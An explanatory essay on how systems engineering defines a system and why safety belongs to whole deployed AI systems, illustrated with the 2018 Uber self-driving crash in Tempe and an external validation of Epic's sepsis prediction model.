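# The systems-engineering definition of a system, and what it means for the safety of AI

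## What counts as a system, and where an AI model fits

Systems engineering is the discipline of designing, building and running things that consist of many parts, such as aircraft, railways and power grids. Separate specialists make the parts, and systems engineers are responsible for making sure the parts work together. For most of this century, the discipline's standard definition of a system has been a "combination of interacting elements organized to achieve one or more stated purposes". It comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a joint standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

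The definition matters for AI because people use "AI model" and "AI system" almost interchangeably, although a safety test of one does not cover the other. An AI model is a trained network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that computes an output from them. Hardly anyone uses a model in that form. Someone who types a question into a chatbot reaches the model through an app, standing instructions and filters, all run by a company whose staff can change them overnight. Model-level analysis tests or changes the model alone, while system-level analysis also covers the model's interactions with software, people and surroundings. Which analysis suits a given danger depends partly on what counts as the system, and engineers were already arguing about that before chatbots existed.

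### The 2015 definition, clause by clause

An ISO text becomes a standard only if at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote approve it, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, *Systems and software engineering* (2015). Its definition of a system is therefore one that many industries could accept, and readers should not expect it to settle philosophical questions.

Elements are the discrete parts of a system. They can be hardware, software, data, humans, processes (such as one for providing service to users), procedures (such as a set of operator instructions), facilities, materials or naturally occurring entities. The list has no ranking, so a sheet of instructions on a control-room wall is an element in the same sense as the computer below it and the person who reads the sheet. Everyday talk about "computer systems" usually leaves out the people, which is its biggest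 difference from the engineers' usage.

The elements must also interact. Crates of aircraft parts in a warehouse are not yet an aircraft, because the parts don't act on one another. An interface is the point where two elements meet and act on or communicate with each other, and engineers put much of their work into interfaces. *Systems engineering*, a free online course from the Open University, adds the test that being in the system affects each element, and that removing an element would change how the system runs.

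The word "organized" implies an organiser, and the 2015 edition covers only systems that humans have created. SEBoK's *System (glossary)*, an entry in the online Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, likewise advises readers to reserve the definition for engineered systems, built for a purpose that brings value to somebody.

The definition also requires a stated purpose, which means that someone has declared what the system is for. *What is a System?*, from the US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) guidance on traffic technology, gives a practical reason for this requirement, which is that nobody can define what a project must build without knowing its purpose. It adds that engineers who know the purpose can measure the parts and their integration at every step from preliminary design to operation.

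Yet the FHWA page also lists household appliances, weapon systems and "even the solar system" as examples of the same definition. The solar system doesn't meet that definition, because although the Sun and the planets interact, nobody organised them to achieve anything or stated a purpose for them. This suggests that practitioners use "system" both in a wide sense, which requires only that parts influence one another, and in a narrow sense, for things that people build.

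### From purpose to behaviour

Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general system theory, defined a system in 1968 without mentioning purpose. SEBoK gives his definition as "a set of elements in interaction" and calls it the systems-science definition, valid for natural, social and technical systems. *System Revisited- Again* (Quayle, 2024) quotes him as writing of elements "standing in inter-relations", which is wider still, since two things can be related without acting on each other. The solar system and a pond are both systems under either wording.

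In 2023 the standard's definition of a system moved closer to von Bertalanffy's. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the edition of 15288 that replaced the 2015 text, defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show some stated behaviour or meaning that no part shows by itself. The definition no longer mentions purpose, and the word "stated" now applies to the behaviour. The foreword lists "updates to the terms and definitions" among the main changes but gives no reason for this one. A companion standard, 24641, published as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and Software engineering* (2023), reproduces the definition. It covers engineering with "models", meaning simplified representations such as diagrams and simulations, not trained networks.

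The definition likely originated in a project of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the discipline's professional society. A group of its fellows began to review the society's definitions in 2016 and received more than 350 comments on a draft. *Systems Engineering and System Definitions* (Sillitto, Martin and colleagues, 2019) gives the resulting definition. It is nearly word for word the one that ISO, IEC and IEEE adopted four years later, except that it does not require behaviour to be "stated". INCOSE moved purpose from the general definition of a system to a separate definition of an engineered system, which someone has designed or adapted to achieve intended purposes in an anticipated operating environment. By these definitions, the solar system is a system and a traffic-control centre is an engineered system.

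The word "stated" in the 15288 definition matters to anyone who studies accidents. Suppose that a chatbot, its users and its retraining schedule together produce a harmful pattern that nobody foresaw. Under INCOSE's definition, these parts form a system as soon as they jointly show behaviour that none of them shows alone, but 15288 also requires someone to have stated that behaviour. It does not specify who must state it or when, so an investigator could presumably do so afterwards. Read strictly, though, the 2023 text still favours behaviour that the designers had in mind.

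Systems theorists call a property emergent when it belongs to the whole and arises from how the parts interact. Sillitto and colleagues regard emergence as what distinguishes systems from everything else, but they left the word out of their definition because it can also mean that a property takes people by surprise. A bicycle's ability to stay upright under a rider is emergent in the engineers' sense, though it surprises nobody. AI researchers often use the word in a third sense, calling an ability emergent when large models have it and smaller ones lack it. That kind of emergence can occur inside a single model, but the systems engineers' kind is the one that matters for system-level analysis.

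Quayle, an engineer who addressed INCOSE's 2024 symposium, objected that the society's definition leaves out emergence, architecture and function, and that its contrast between physical and conceptual systems does not match the philosophers' distinction between concrete and abstract. He concluded that no scientific definition of "system" is possible, because the concept is too far removed from any particular domain, and he recommended narrower definitions for narrower fields. The November 2025 version of SEBoK still applies the definitions of 1968 and 2015, but predicts that INCOSE's will become the default as its use spreads.

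Quayle's pessimism seems justified for the general term, but it matters less because all of these definitions agree that a system has several parts and that the connections among them matter. None of them restricts the parts to technology. For AI, the open question is which parts to count, and the general definitions leave that decision to whoever draws the system's boundary.

### Boundary, environment and enabling systems

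A boundary separates what belongs to a system from what belongs to its environment. The entry *system* (2024) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines a system as a combination of interacting parts that collectively has one or more purposes. A note adds that the boundary may be real or abstract, and that it "can be flexible and can change over time".

A system's boundary separates it from its environment, which the Open University course defines as whatever influences the system in some important way but lies outside its direct control. Weather, for example, is part of an aircraft's environment. The course also describes how designers at the software company Autodesk drew the boundary of a product called Workcenter around what would fit in the box. They saw their job as designing a piece of software, so they designed only that. A broader boundary would have included the consultancy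 that customers needed before they could make the software work. The boundary is easy to move on paper early in a project, but it gets steadily harder to move as it becomes embedded in the design and the budget.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2023 uses the term "enabling system" for a system that supports another during its life but "does not necessarily contribute directly to its function during operation". The usual example is a production line. For an AI model, the counterpart is the training pipeline, which consists of the data collection, the computing clusters and the people who rate sample answers. The word "necessarily" allows for an enabling system that also contributes during operation, and a training pipeline can do this. A car factory has finished its work on a car when the car leaves the gate, but an AI developer may go on collecting users' reactions and train the next version on them.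 The pipeline then both enables the system and takes part in its behaviour. An analyst who treats training only as an enabling system may miss this feedback loop.

Operators are the hardest case to classify. An operator is the individual or organisation that runs a system, while a user draws on its output, and one person can be both. Under a note in the 2023 edition, an analyst can count an individual operator, together with their knowledge, skills and instructions, as an element of the system. Under another note, an operator performs operations *of* a system if the operating instructions lie inside the system's boundary, and *on* a system if they lie outside it. For example, if a company writes rules for the staff who monitor an automated process and treats those rules as part of its product, the monitoring is one of the system's operations. If the rules belong to somebody else, the staff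 are acting on the system from outside. The physical arrangement is the same in both cases, but the analyst must examine different things.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24641 is stricter about what counts as a complete system. According to a note in the standard, a complete system includes all the equipment, facilities, programs, documentation, services and personnel that it needs for "self-sufficient use in its intended environment". A model's weights on a disk are far from a complete system by this definition.

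### The parts of a chatbot

The table below sorts the parts of a typical deployed chatbot into the kinds of element the standard lists. The introduction to the 2023 edition adds services to the 2015 list, and the table includes them because most chatbots depend on some. The assignments are illustrative, and products differ.

| Kind of element | Examples in a deployed chatbot |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The servers and specialised chips that run the model; the user's phone or laptop |
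| Software | The code that runs the network; the app; filters that screen questions and answers; tools such as a web browser or a calculator |
| Data | The model's weights; the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation; the conversation so far; documents that the software looks up |
| Humans | Engineers on call; staff who review reported conversations; users, if the boundary includes them |
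| Processes | Answering users; handling complaints; testing and releasing a new version |
| Procedures | Written rules for when staff switch off a feature or withdraw a version |
| Services | Rented cloud computing; an outside search engine |
| Facilities | Data centres and offices |
| Materials | Coolant for the chips |
| Naturally occurring entities | Outside air or river water that carries the heat away |

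The model fits in two rows of the table, because its weights are data and the code that runs them is software. It is probably the most expensive element in the table and the one that most affects what the user reads, but it has no special status in the standard.

INCOSE distinguishes between physical and conceptual systems. Sillitto and colleagues class software as a conceptual system, a structure of information whose elements are related to each other but do not interact. Interaction begins when a physical system, in this case a computer, carries out the instructions. If that is right, a file of weights does nothing until someone supplies hardware, electricity and an input. This explains why two people can examine the same model and reasonably disagree about its dangers, because each has imagined it running in different surroundings.

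The row for humans is conditional, and the standard has no rule that settles the condition. Users strongly influence a chatbot but are outside the company's control, so under the Open University's test they are part of the environment. But if the stated purpose is to help people reach sound decisions, the user is an element of the system, because a decision requires someone to make it. If the purpose is narrower, such as producing accurate text, the user is outside the system again. The boundary depends on the purpose, which is one reason the choice of purpose is so contentious.

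### Who draws the system, and who decides what it is for

If an analyst can move a system's boundary by restating its purpose, the system may not exist independently of the analyst. In *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice* (1981), the British management scientist Peter Checkland criticised engineers for treating the world as a collection of systems to be repaired. In his view, a system is a way of organising an inquiry into a messy situation. His followers often use the example of a prison, which can be described as a system for punishing offenders, reforming them, protecting the public, or training young offenders in crime. Each description includes different elements and measures success differently, and an analyst cannot choose among them just by inspecting the prison.

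INCOSE's fellows call this outlook constructivist and give it a short section. On this view, as Sillitto and colleagues describe it, a system is something that an observer recognises, and systems do not exist in the world independently of the human mind. The same document sounds more realist elsewhere, where it requires a physical system to show observable properties that its parts do not show separately or in other combinations. The fellows do not try to reconcile the two views. The Open University course sides with Checkland. It argues that nobody sees, hears or smells a system; people perceive objects and other people, and attach a label to them. A fountain pen becomes a different object of design once someone calls it a system for turning thoughts into marks on paper. The course describes systems as "in the eye of the beholder", but adds that this makes systems work no more subjective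 than any other engineering.

The constructivist point that observers choose a system's boundary is correct, but some choices are worse than others for analyzing a given loss, because the injury itself does not depend on where they draw it. If someone is harmed because an alarm went unread, an analysis whose boundary excludes the alarm's reader cannot explain the harm, however careful the work within that boundary.

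A related dispute concerns how to identify a system's purpose. The 2015 definition relies on a declared purpose, and makers have an interest in declaring a flattering one. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics (the study of control and feedback) to organisations, proposed ignoring such declarations. "The purpose of a system is what it does," he wrote. The collection of quotations *Anthony Stafford Beer* lists the line under his book *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985). He argued that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something it constantly fails to do. In another remark, reproduced in Quality Digest, he said that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

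Beer's rule helps an analyst avoid being misled by public relations. Taken literally, though, it leaves no way to identify a failure. If an aircraft crashes, crashing was something it did, and an engineer who is not allowed to appeal to a stated purpose has no standard for calling the crash a malfunction. The word "constantly" in Beer's justification limits this problem. He was speaking of what an organisation does year after year, and on that reading a single crash is not evidence of purpose.

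Chatbots are a difficult case for both camps. The maker of a brake can state its purpose so exactly that every failure is plain, but the maker of a general assistant tends to declare something like "helping people with their tasks", which excludes very little. Users also bring purposes of their own that the company never wrote down. A stated purpose this loose is a poor standard for judging the product, so it makes sense to watch what the product regularly does, as Beer advised, while still holding the maker to the declared purpose. Legislators have reasons to prefer the declaration, and EU law attaches duties to a related term, the "intended purpose".

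### Why safety belongs to the whole

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2023 defines safety as the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Engineers call such a state a hazard. The companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24641, defines safety as the avoidance of injury or harm through the use or misuse of the system. It defines reliability as the ability of "the system or the component" to perform its required functions for a specified period under stated conditions. Both standards treat safety as a property that only a system has, although a component can be reliable.

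The drafters do not argue for the difference, but a valve that closes within a tenth of a second illustrates the likely reason. An engineer can open and close it a million times on a bench and report how often it sticks, which is a fact about the valve. Whether a tenth of a second is safe depends on the pressure in the pipe, what flows through it and who is standing nearby, none of which the bench test measures. Harm requires a victim and a path to the victim, and for most components both lie outside the component. The mention of misuse means the analyst must also consider people who do not follow the instructions.

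In 2013 John Thomas, then president of INCOSE, wrote to his colleagues that everyone recognises taking a 60-degree curve at 200 miles per hour as something a whole vehicle does. Safety, privacy and availability are also behaviours of the whole system. Yet systems engineers had habitually assigned safety requirements to specialists, who then built safe parts. Thomas agreed that safe parts make a system safer, but said they are not enough, because the parts must also interact "in a safe manner". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reprints the passage in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), and likewise treats security as an emergent property of a system.

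Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has studied software-related accidents since the 1980s, makes the fullest case for distinguishing safety from reliability in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that neither implies the other. A lift that won't move whenever a sensor reading looks doubtful is unreliable but safe, because it often strands people but rarely hurts them. A system can also be reliable but unsafe if every component does what its specification requires and the combination kills someone.

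Her example of the latter is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that sent its last signal shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere in December 1999. The craft was meant to descend on rocket engines, which the software would shut off when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded while the craft was high above the surface, and the jolt could make the sensors emit a brief false signal. Engineers knew about such signals and regarded them as normal, but the software could store one as a sign of touchdown. It would then have cut the engines when it began to act on the sensor data, about 40 metres up, and the craft would have fallen. The legs unfolded as they should, and the software responded to a touchdown signal as its programmers had been told it should, but nobody had dealt with the effect of the unfolding on the software.

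The lander sent no data during its descent, so the review board could name premature engine shutdown only as the most probable cause of the loss. One may also object that a component did fail, since software that mistakes a jolt for a landing is bad software. Leveson replies that engineers measure a component's reliability against its requirements, and the requirements given to the programmers did not mention the false signals. Testing the software against those requirements would have found nothing wrong. One can call the requirements defective, but engineers can find that defect only by considering the legs and the software together. Leveson later built a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), around this argument.

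An AI model fits the argument imperfectly. The lander's software had written requirements. A large language model has nothing comparable, only a training objective, a policy its developer hopes it will follow and a set of tests, so calling a model "reliable" usually means that it scored well on the tests. This weakens any comparison with a component that met all its requirements. Good test scores are still weak evidence that a product is safe, because passing tests guarantees less than meeting a specification would.

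The definitions also allow an engineer to analyse the model by itself. The processes in 15288 apply recursively, to a system and then to each of its elements, and an engineer may treat any element as the system of interest. A running network meets the 2023 definition because its parts together produce sentences, which no single weight does. When the model is the system of interest, its filters, tools, operators and users become its environment, and the phrase "under defined conditions" in the definition of safety must cover all of them. A finding that the model is safe applies to the conditions the analyst wrote down, and it no longer applies when a company adds a tool, removes a filter or sells the product to a different group of people.

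## The 2018 Uber crash: a driving model and its operator

The conditions surrounding driving software include the car's brakes and the person in the driver's seat. Both mattered in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

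The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency looks for causes and does not assign blame. Its investigators examined everything from the car's sensor log to the governor's executive orders, so the boundary of the analysis can be widened one step at a time.

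### The last six seconds

Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The prediction depended on the object's label and its tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded that history. Each label except "other" came with typical goals. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally continue along the lane. The software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary.

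The table combines the sensor log with video of the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | None | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg; the car is doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The new label has no history |
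| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Each switch erases the history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | History lost again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay before braking begins |
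| About 1 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | The delay ends and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | The operator takes the wheel; the car is doing 39 mph |

Almost every time the software gave a new label to a woman crossing the road, it treated her as a new, motionless object, because it could not work out a walking speed from a single position. When a label lasted long enough for the software to track her movement, its prediction was still wrong, because it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, though that label might have helped. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from the movements of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian.

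Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take control, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The car did slow before it hit Herzberg, but mostly for a right turn on its planned route.

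### What a test of the perception software would have found

The closest counterpart to an AI model in this car is the perception software, which detected and labelled objects. A tester could have replayed sensor recordings of people pushing bicycles across a road and checked whether the software labelled them correctly. On the data from Tempe, that test would have exposed a serious fault, since the software had more than five seconds to label Herzberg correctly and never did. A tester who also examined the path predictions would have found the loss of tracking history. Model-level analysis would have been worth doing, because faults in the software contributed to the crash.

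After the crash, Uber simulated the circumstances of that night using a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. According to the results Uber gave the NTSB, the new version labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and braked in time to prevent the crash. This suggests that better software alone could have saved her, but it is weak evidence about other crashes, because Uber's engineers already knew how this one had happened.

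The Tempe crash thus differs from the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, Leveson's example of an unsafe spacecraft whose parts met their requirements. But Uber could not have learned how dangerous its fault was by testing the labels. The NTSB expected a prototype to make mistakes, and concluded that the risk from them depended on the other safeguards around it. In a car with a second braking system, the same wrong labels might have caused nothing worse than a sudden stop.

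Uber knew that people cross roads where there is no crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies to prepare them for this. But the software was not designed to anticipate these pedestrians. In effect, Uber had assigned the task of dealing with them to the operator, and no test of the software could show whether she was able to do it.

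### The car's own brakes

Volvo sold the XC90 with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Volvo and Uber arranged for these functions to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies explained that their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Each braking system could work by itself, so the problem lay in the interface between them.

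Volvo simulated the crash with its own functions switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car arrived late enough for her to walk out of its path, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when braking would have started.

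Independent evidence supports the simulation, however. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, re-enacted the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. An unmodified XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the standard car "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, and that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, so the incompatibility was solvable.

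Uber's software had limited emergency braking, and Volvo's emergency braking was disabled because Uber's software was running. Neither company could have discovered this combination by testing its own software.

### The person in the driver's seat

Because one set of brakes was disabled and the other restrained, Uber relied on Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although company policy prohibited phone use. Video from a camera facing the driver's seat shows that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

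The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in view about 243 feet ahead, and the driver would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds, or by about two seconds before impact. The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before. Even a warning at 1.2 seconds would have come too late for a full stop, though it might have allowed a swerve or a slower impact. For the safeguard to work, the operator had to notice Herzberg without help from the software.

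People are bad at this kind of watching. Automation complacency is the decline in performance that occurs when someone supervises an automated system too loosely, usually because it rarely fails. Each uneventful trip gives the supervisor another reason to think that looking away is harmless, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, and the NTSB had already identified overreliance on automation in two crashes of cars with driver-assistance features. Complacency differs from alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because warnings come too often. Research that the NTSB cites also indicates that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making the software more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less effective, and the net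 effect on safety can't be calculated from separate tests of the software and the supervisor.

Streaming a show was against the rules. The NTSB accepted that the distraction was deliberate but also called it a typical effect of complacency. It had no direct evidence of Vasquez's reasons. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this. Other evidence suggests that she was not the only operator with this problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, even though they checked the videos infrequently. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so many violations found in so few checks, the policy was poor evidence that operators were watching the road.

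The claim that a human is watching is therefore about how a person and a machine behave together, and it needs testing like any other safety claim. A company could put operators in cars for whole shifts, stage failures without warning on a closed course, and record how often and how quickly the operators take over. It could also measure where they look on ordinary trips. Uber already had cameras that could record this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber used cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

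### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, monitoring the car's path and noting unusual events. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that the change removed a layer of protection and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

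A second person might not have seen Herzberg either, since their work also involved looking at a screen. The stronger argument is that Vasquez probably wouldn't have streamed a show on her phone for 39 minutes on public roads with a colleague beside her as a reminder of the job. This inference is plausible, but nobody tested it by simulation or experiment, whereas the effect of disabling the brakes was tested.

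### The company and the state

Uber's test division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety, though he lacked experience in safety management. These gaps help explain how Uber came to remove or weaken several protections together. Engineers had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking and delaying their own, and managers had an operational reason for removing the second operator. Each decision made the others more dangerous, and Uber had no adequate procedure for assessing the combined risk. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, an organisation-wide set of policies and checks for finding and controlling risks.

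The evidence becomes less direct as the system's boundary widens. For example, the NTSB also cited Uber's sporadic drug testing as a sign of a poor safety culture, but found that operator impairment played no part in the crash. Nobody can test whether better management would have changed the outcome, as Volvo did for automatic braking by simulating the crash with it switched on.

Arizona placed almost no conditions on tests with an operator in the car. Under an executive order the governor signed on 1 March 2018, a company testing a car with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that the car met certain basic requirements, such as being able to reach a safe condition if its automation failed. A company testing with an operator inside had to submit nothing and only had to obey the rules for ordinary vehicles. The state, like Uber, assumed without requiring evidence that a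 person in the seat was a safeguard.

Federal policy left this gap open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA do both. It also urged Arizona to allow tests only after approving a plan for managing operators' inattention. After the crash, Pennsylvania adopted guidance that asks for measures against inattention and, above 25 mph, for either a second operator or enhanced training. No comprehensive study had compared the effects of such state rules, so the case for them rested mostly on principle.

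### Cause and legal responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated driving system, because her phone had distracted her. Contributing factors were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against their complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". Further factors were the state's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The software's mislabelling appears in the detailed findings but not in the statement of cause.

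The website Visual Expert called these conclusions "highly surprising", given that the agency accepted the research on how poorly people monitor automation. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but Volvo's simulation indicated that the factory brakes would have too. The criticism therefore has some force, because the facts alone do not explain why the lack of one safeguard is treated as the cause and the lack of the other as background. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, instead emphasized a series of actions and decisions by Uber, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain", according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*.

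Only the operator was held criminally responsible. Arizona prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum of one year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). The offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

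### Automated-vehicle rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system, and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance once cars are on the road (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. A safety management system, which the NTSB recommended to Uber in 2019, is now a condition of approval under these rules.

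The rules also require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach suits hazards that arise from interactions, which a fixed test can easily miss, but it depends heavily on the auditors' competence.

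The regulators left people out of their definition of an automated driving system but covered them through the manufacturer's duties. The definition, as quoted in AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, includes only "the collective hardware and software" that performs the driving. This boundary is narrow by the systems engineers' definition because it excludes any human who must take over. The draft guidance for applying the rules does deal with interactions between the driving system and its users, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A May 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also refers to a gaze directed at the area relevant to driving, presumably as a sign that a user is ready to take control.

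These rules only partly cover Vasquez's job, because they govern the approval of vehicles for sale or service and hers was a prototype. Manufacturers must still support their applications with real-world trials, so some designs will still need test operators. Ordinary drivers who use hands-free assistance have a similar task. The international motoring federation FIA warned, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, that people can mistake this assistance for self-driving and pay less attention to the road, although they remain responsible for the car.

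## A hospital sepsis alarm: the model, its data and the staff

In hospitals, automated warnings often lead to alarm fatigue rather than complacency. One much-studied model issues warnings when it predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances of survival, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing.

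Epic Systems, whose software holds patients' records at more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a patient's risk of sepsis partly from the hospital staff's orders, and an alert helps the patient only if a staff member acts on it.

### What the model predicts, and for whom

The first version is a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that multiplies each item from the patient's electronic record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure keeps the weights small, so that chance patterns in the training data count for less. The inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and sends an alert when the score reaches a threshold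 the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between five and eight, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose six.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic set the weights using past cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped evaluate the model, said Epic had in essence trained it to detect the cases that clinicians had noticed, at the moment they noticed them. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed were presumably missing from the examples.

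Epic said the model was for those patients. TechTarget quotes a company spokesperson as saying its purpose was to "identify early the harder to recognize patients who otherwise might have been missed". This is a stated purpose in the systems engineers' sense, and it puts the staff inside the system's boundary, because whether a patient might have been missed depends on who is working on the ward. Judging the model against that purpose requires knowing what the clinicians would have done without it.

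### The 2021 validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7 per cent) of the patients' 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified sepsis from clinical criteria, such as signs of inflammation together with a failing organ, rather than from billing codes alone. They counted only scores from before a patient met those criteria.

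Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At Michigan's threshold, the model flagged only 33 per cent of the sepsis cases, yet raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospitalisations. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one case.

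The model looks even worse when compared with the staff's own performance. It flagged 843 of the sepsis cases, but only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. Since it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. That ratio depends on the staff as well as the model, because the same scores would have helped more patients at a hospital where doctors were slower to recognise sepsis.

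Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported Epic's objection that the threshold was relatively low. Epic argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one with fewer false alarms. This is a reasonable point about systems, because the right threshold depends on who receives the alert. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67 per cent of cases it already missed, and changing the threshold does not change the AUROC.

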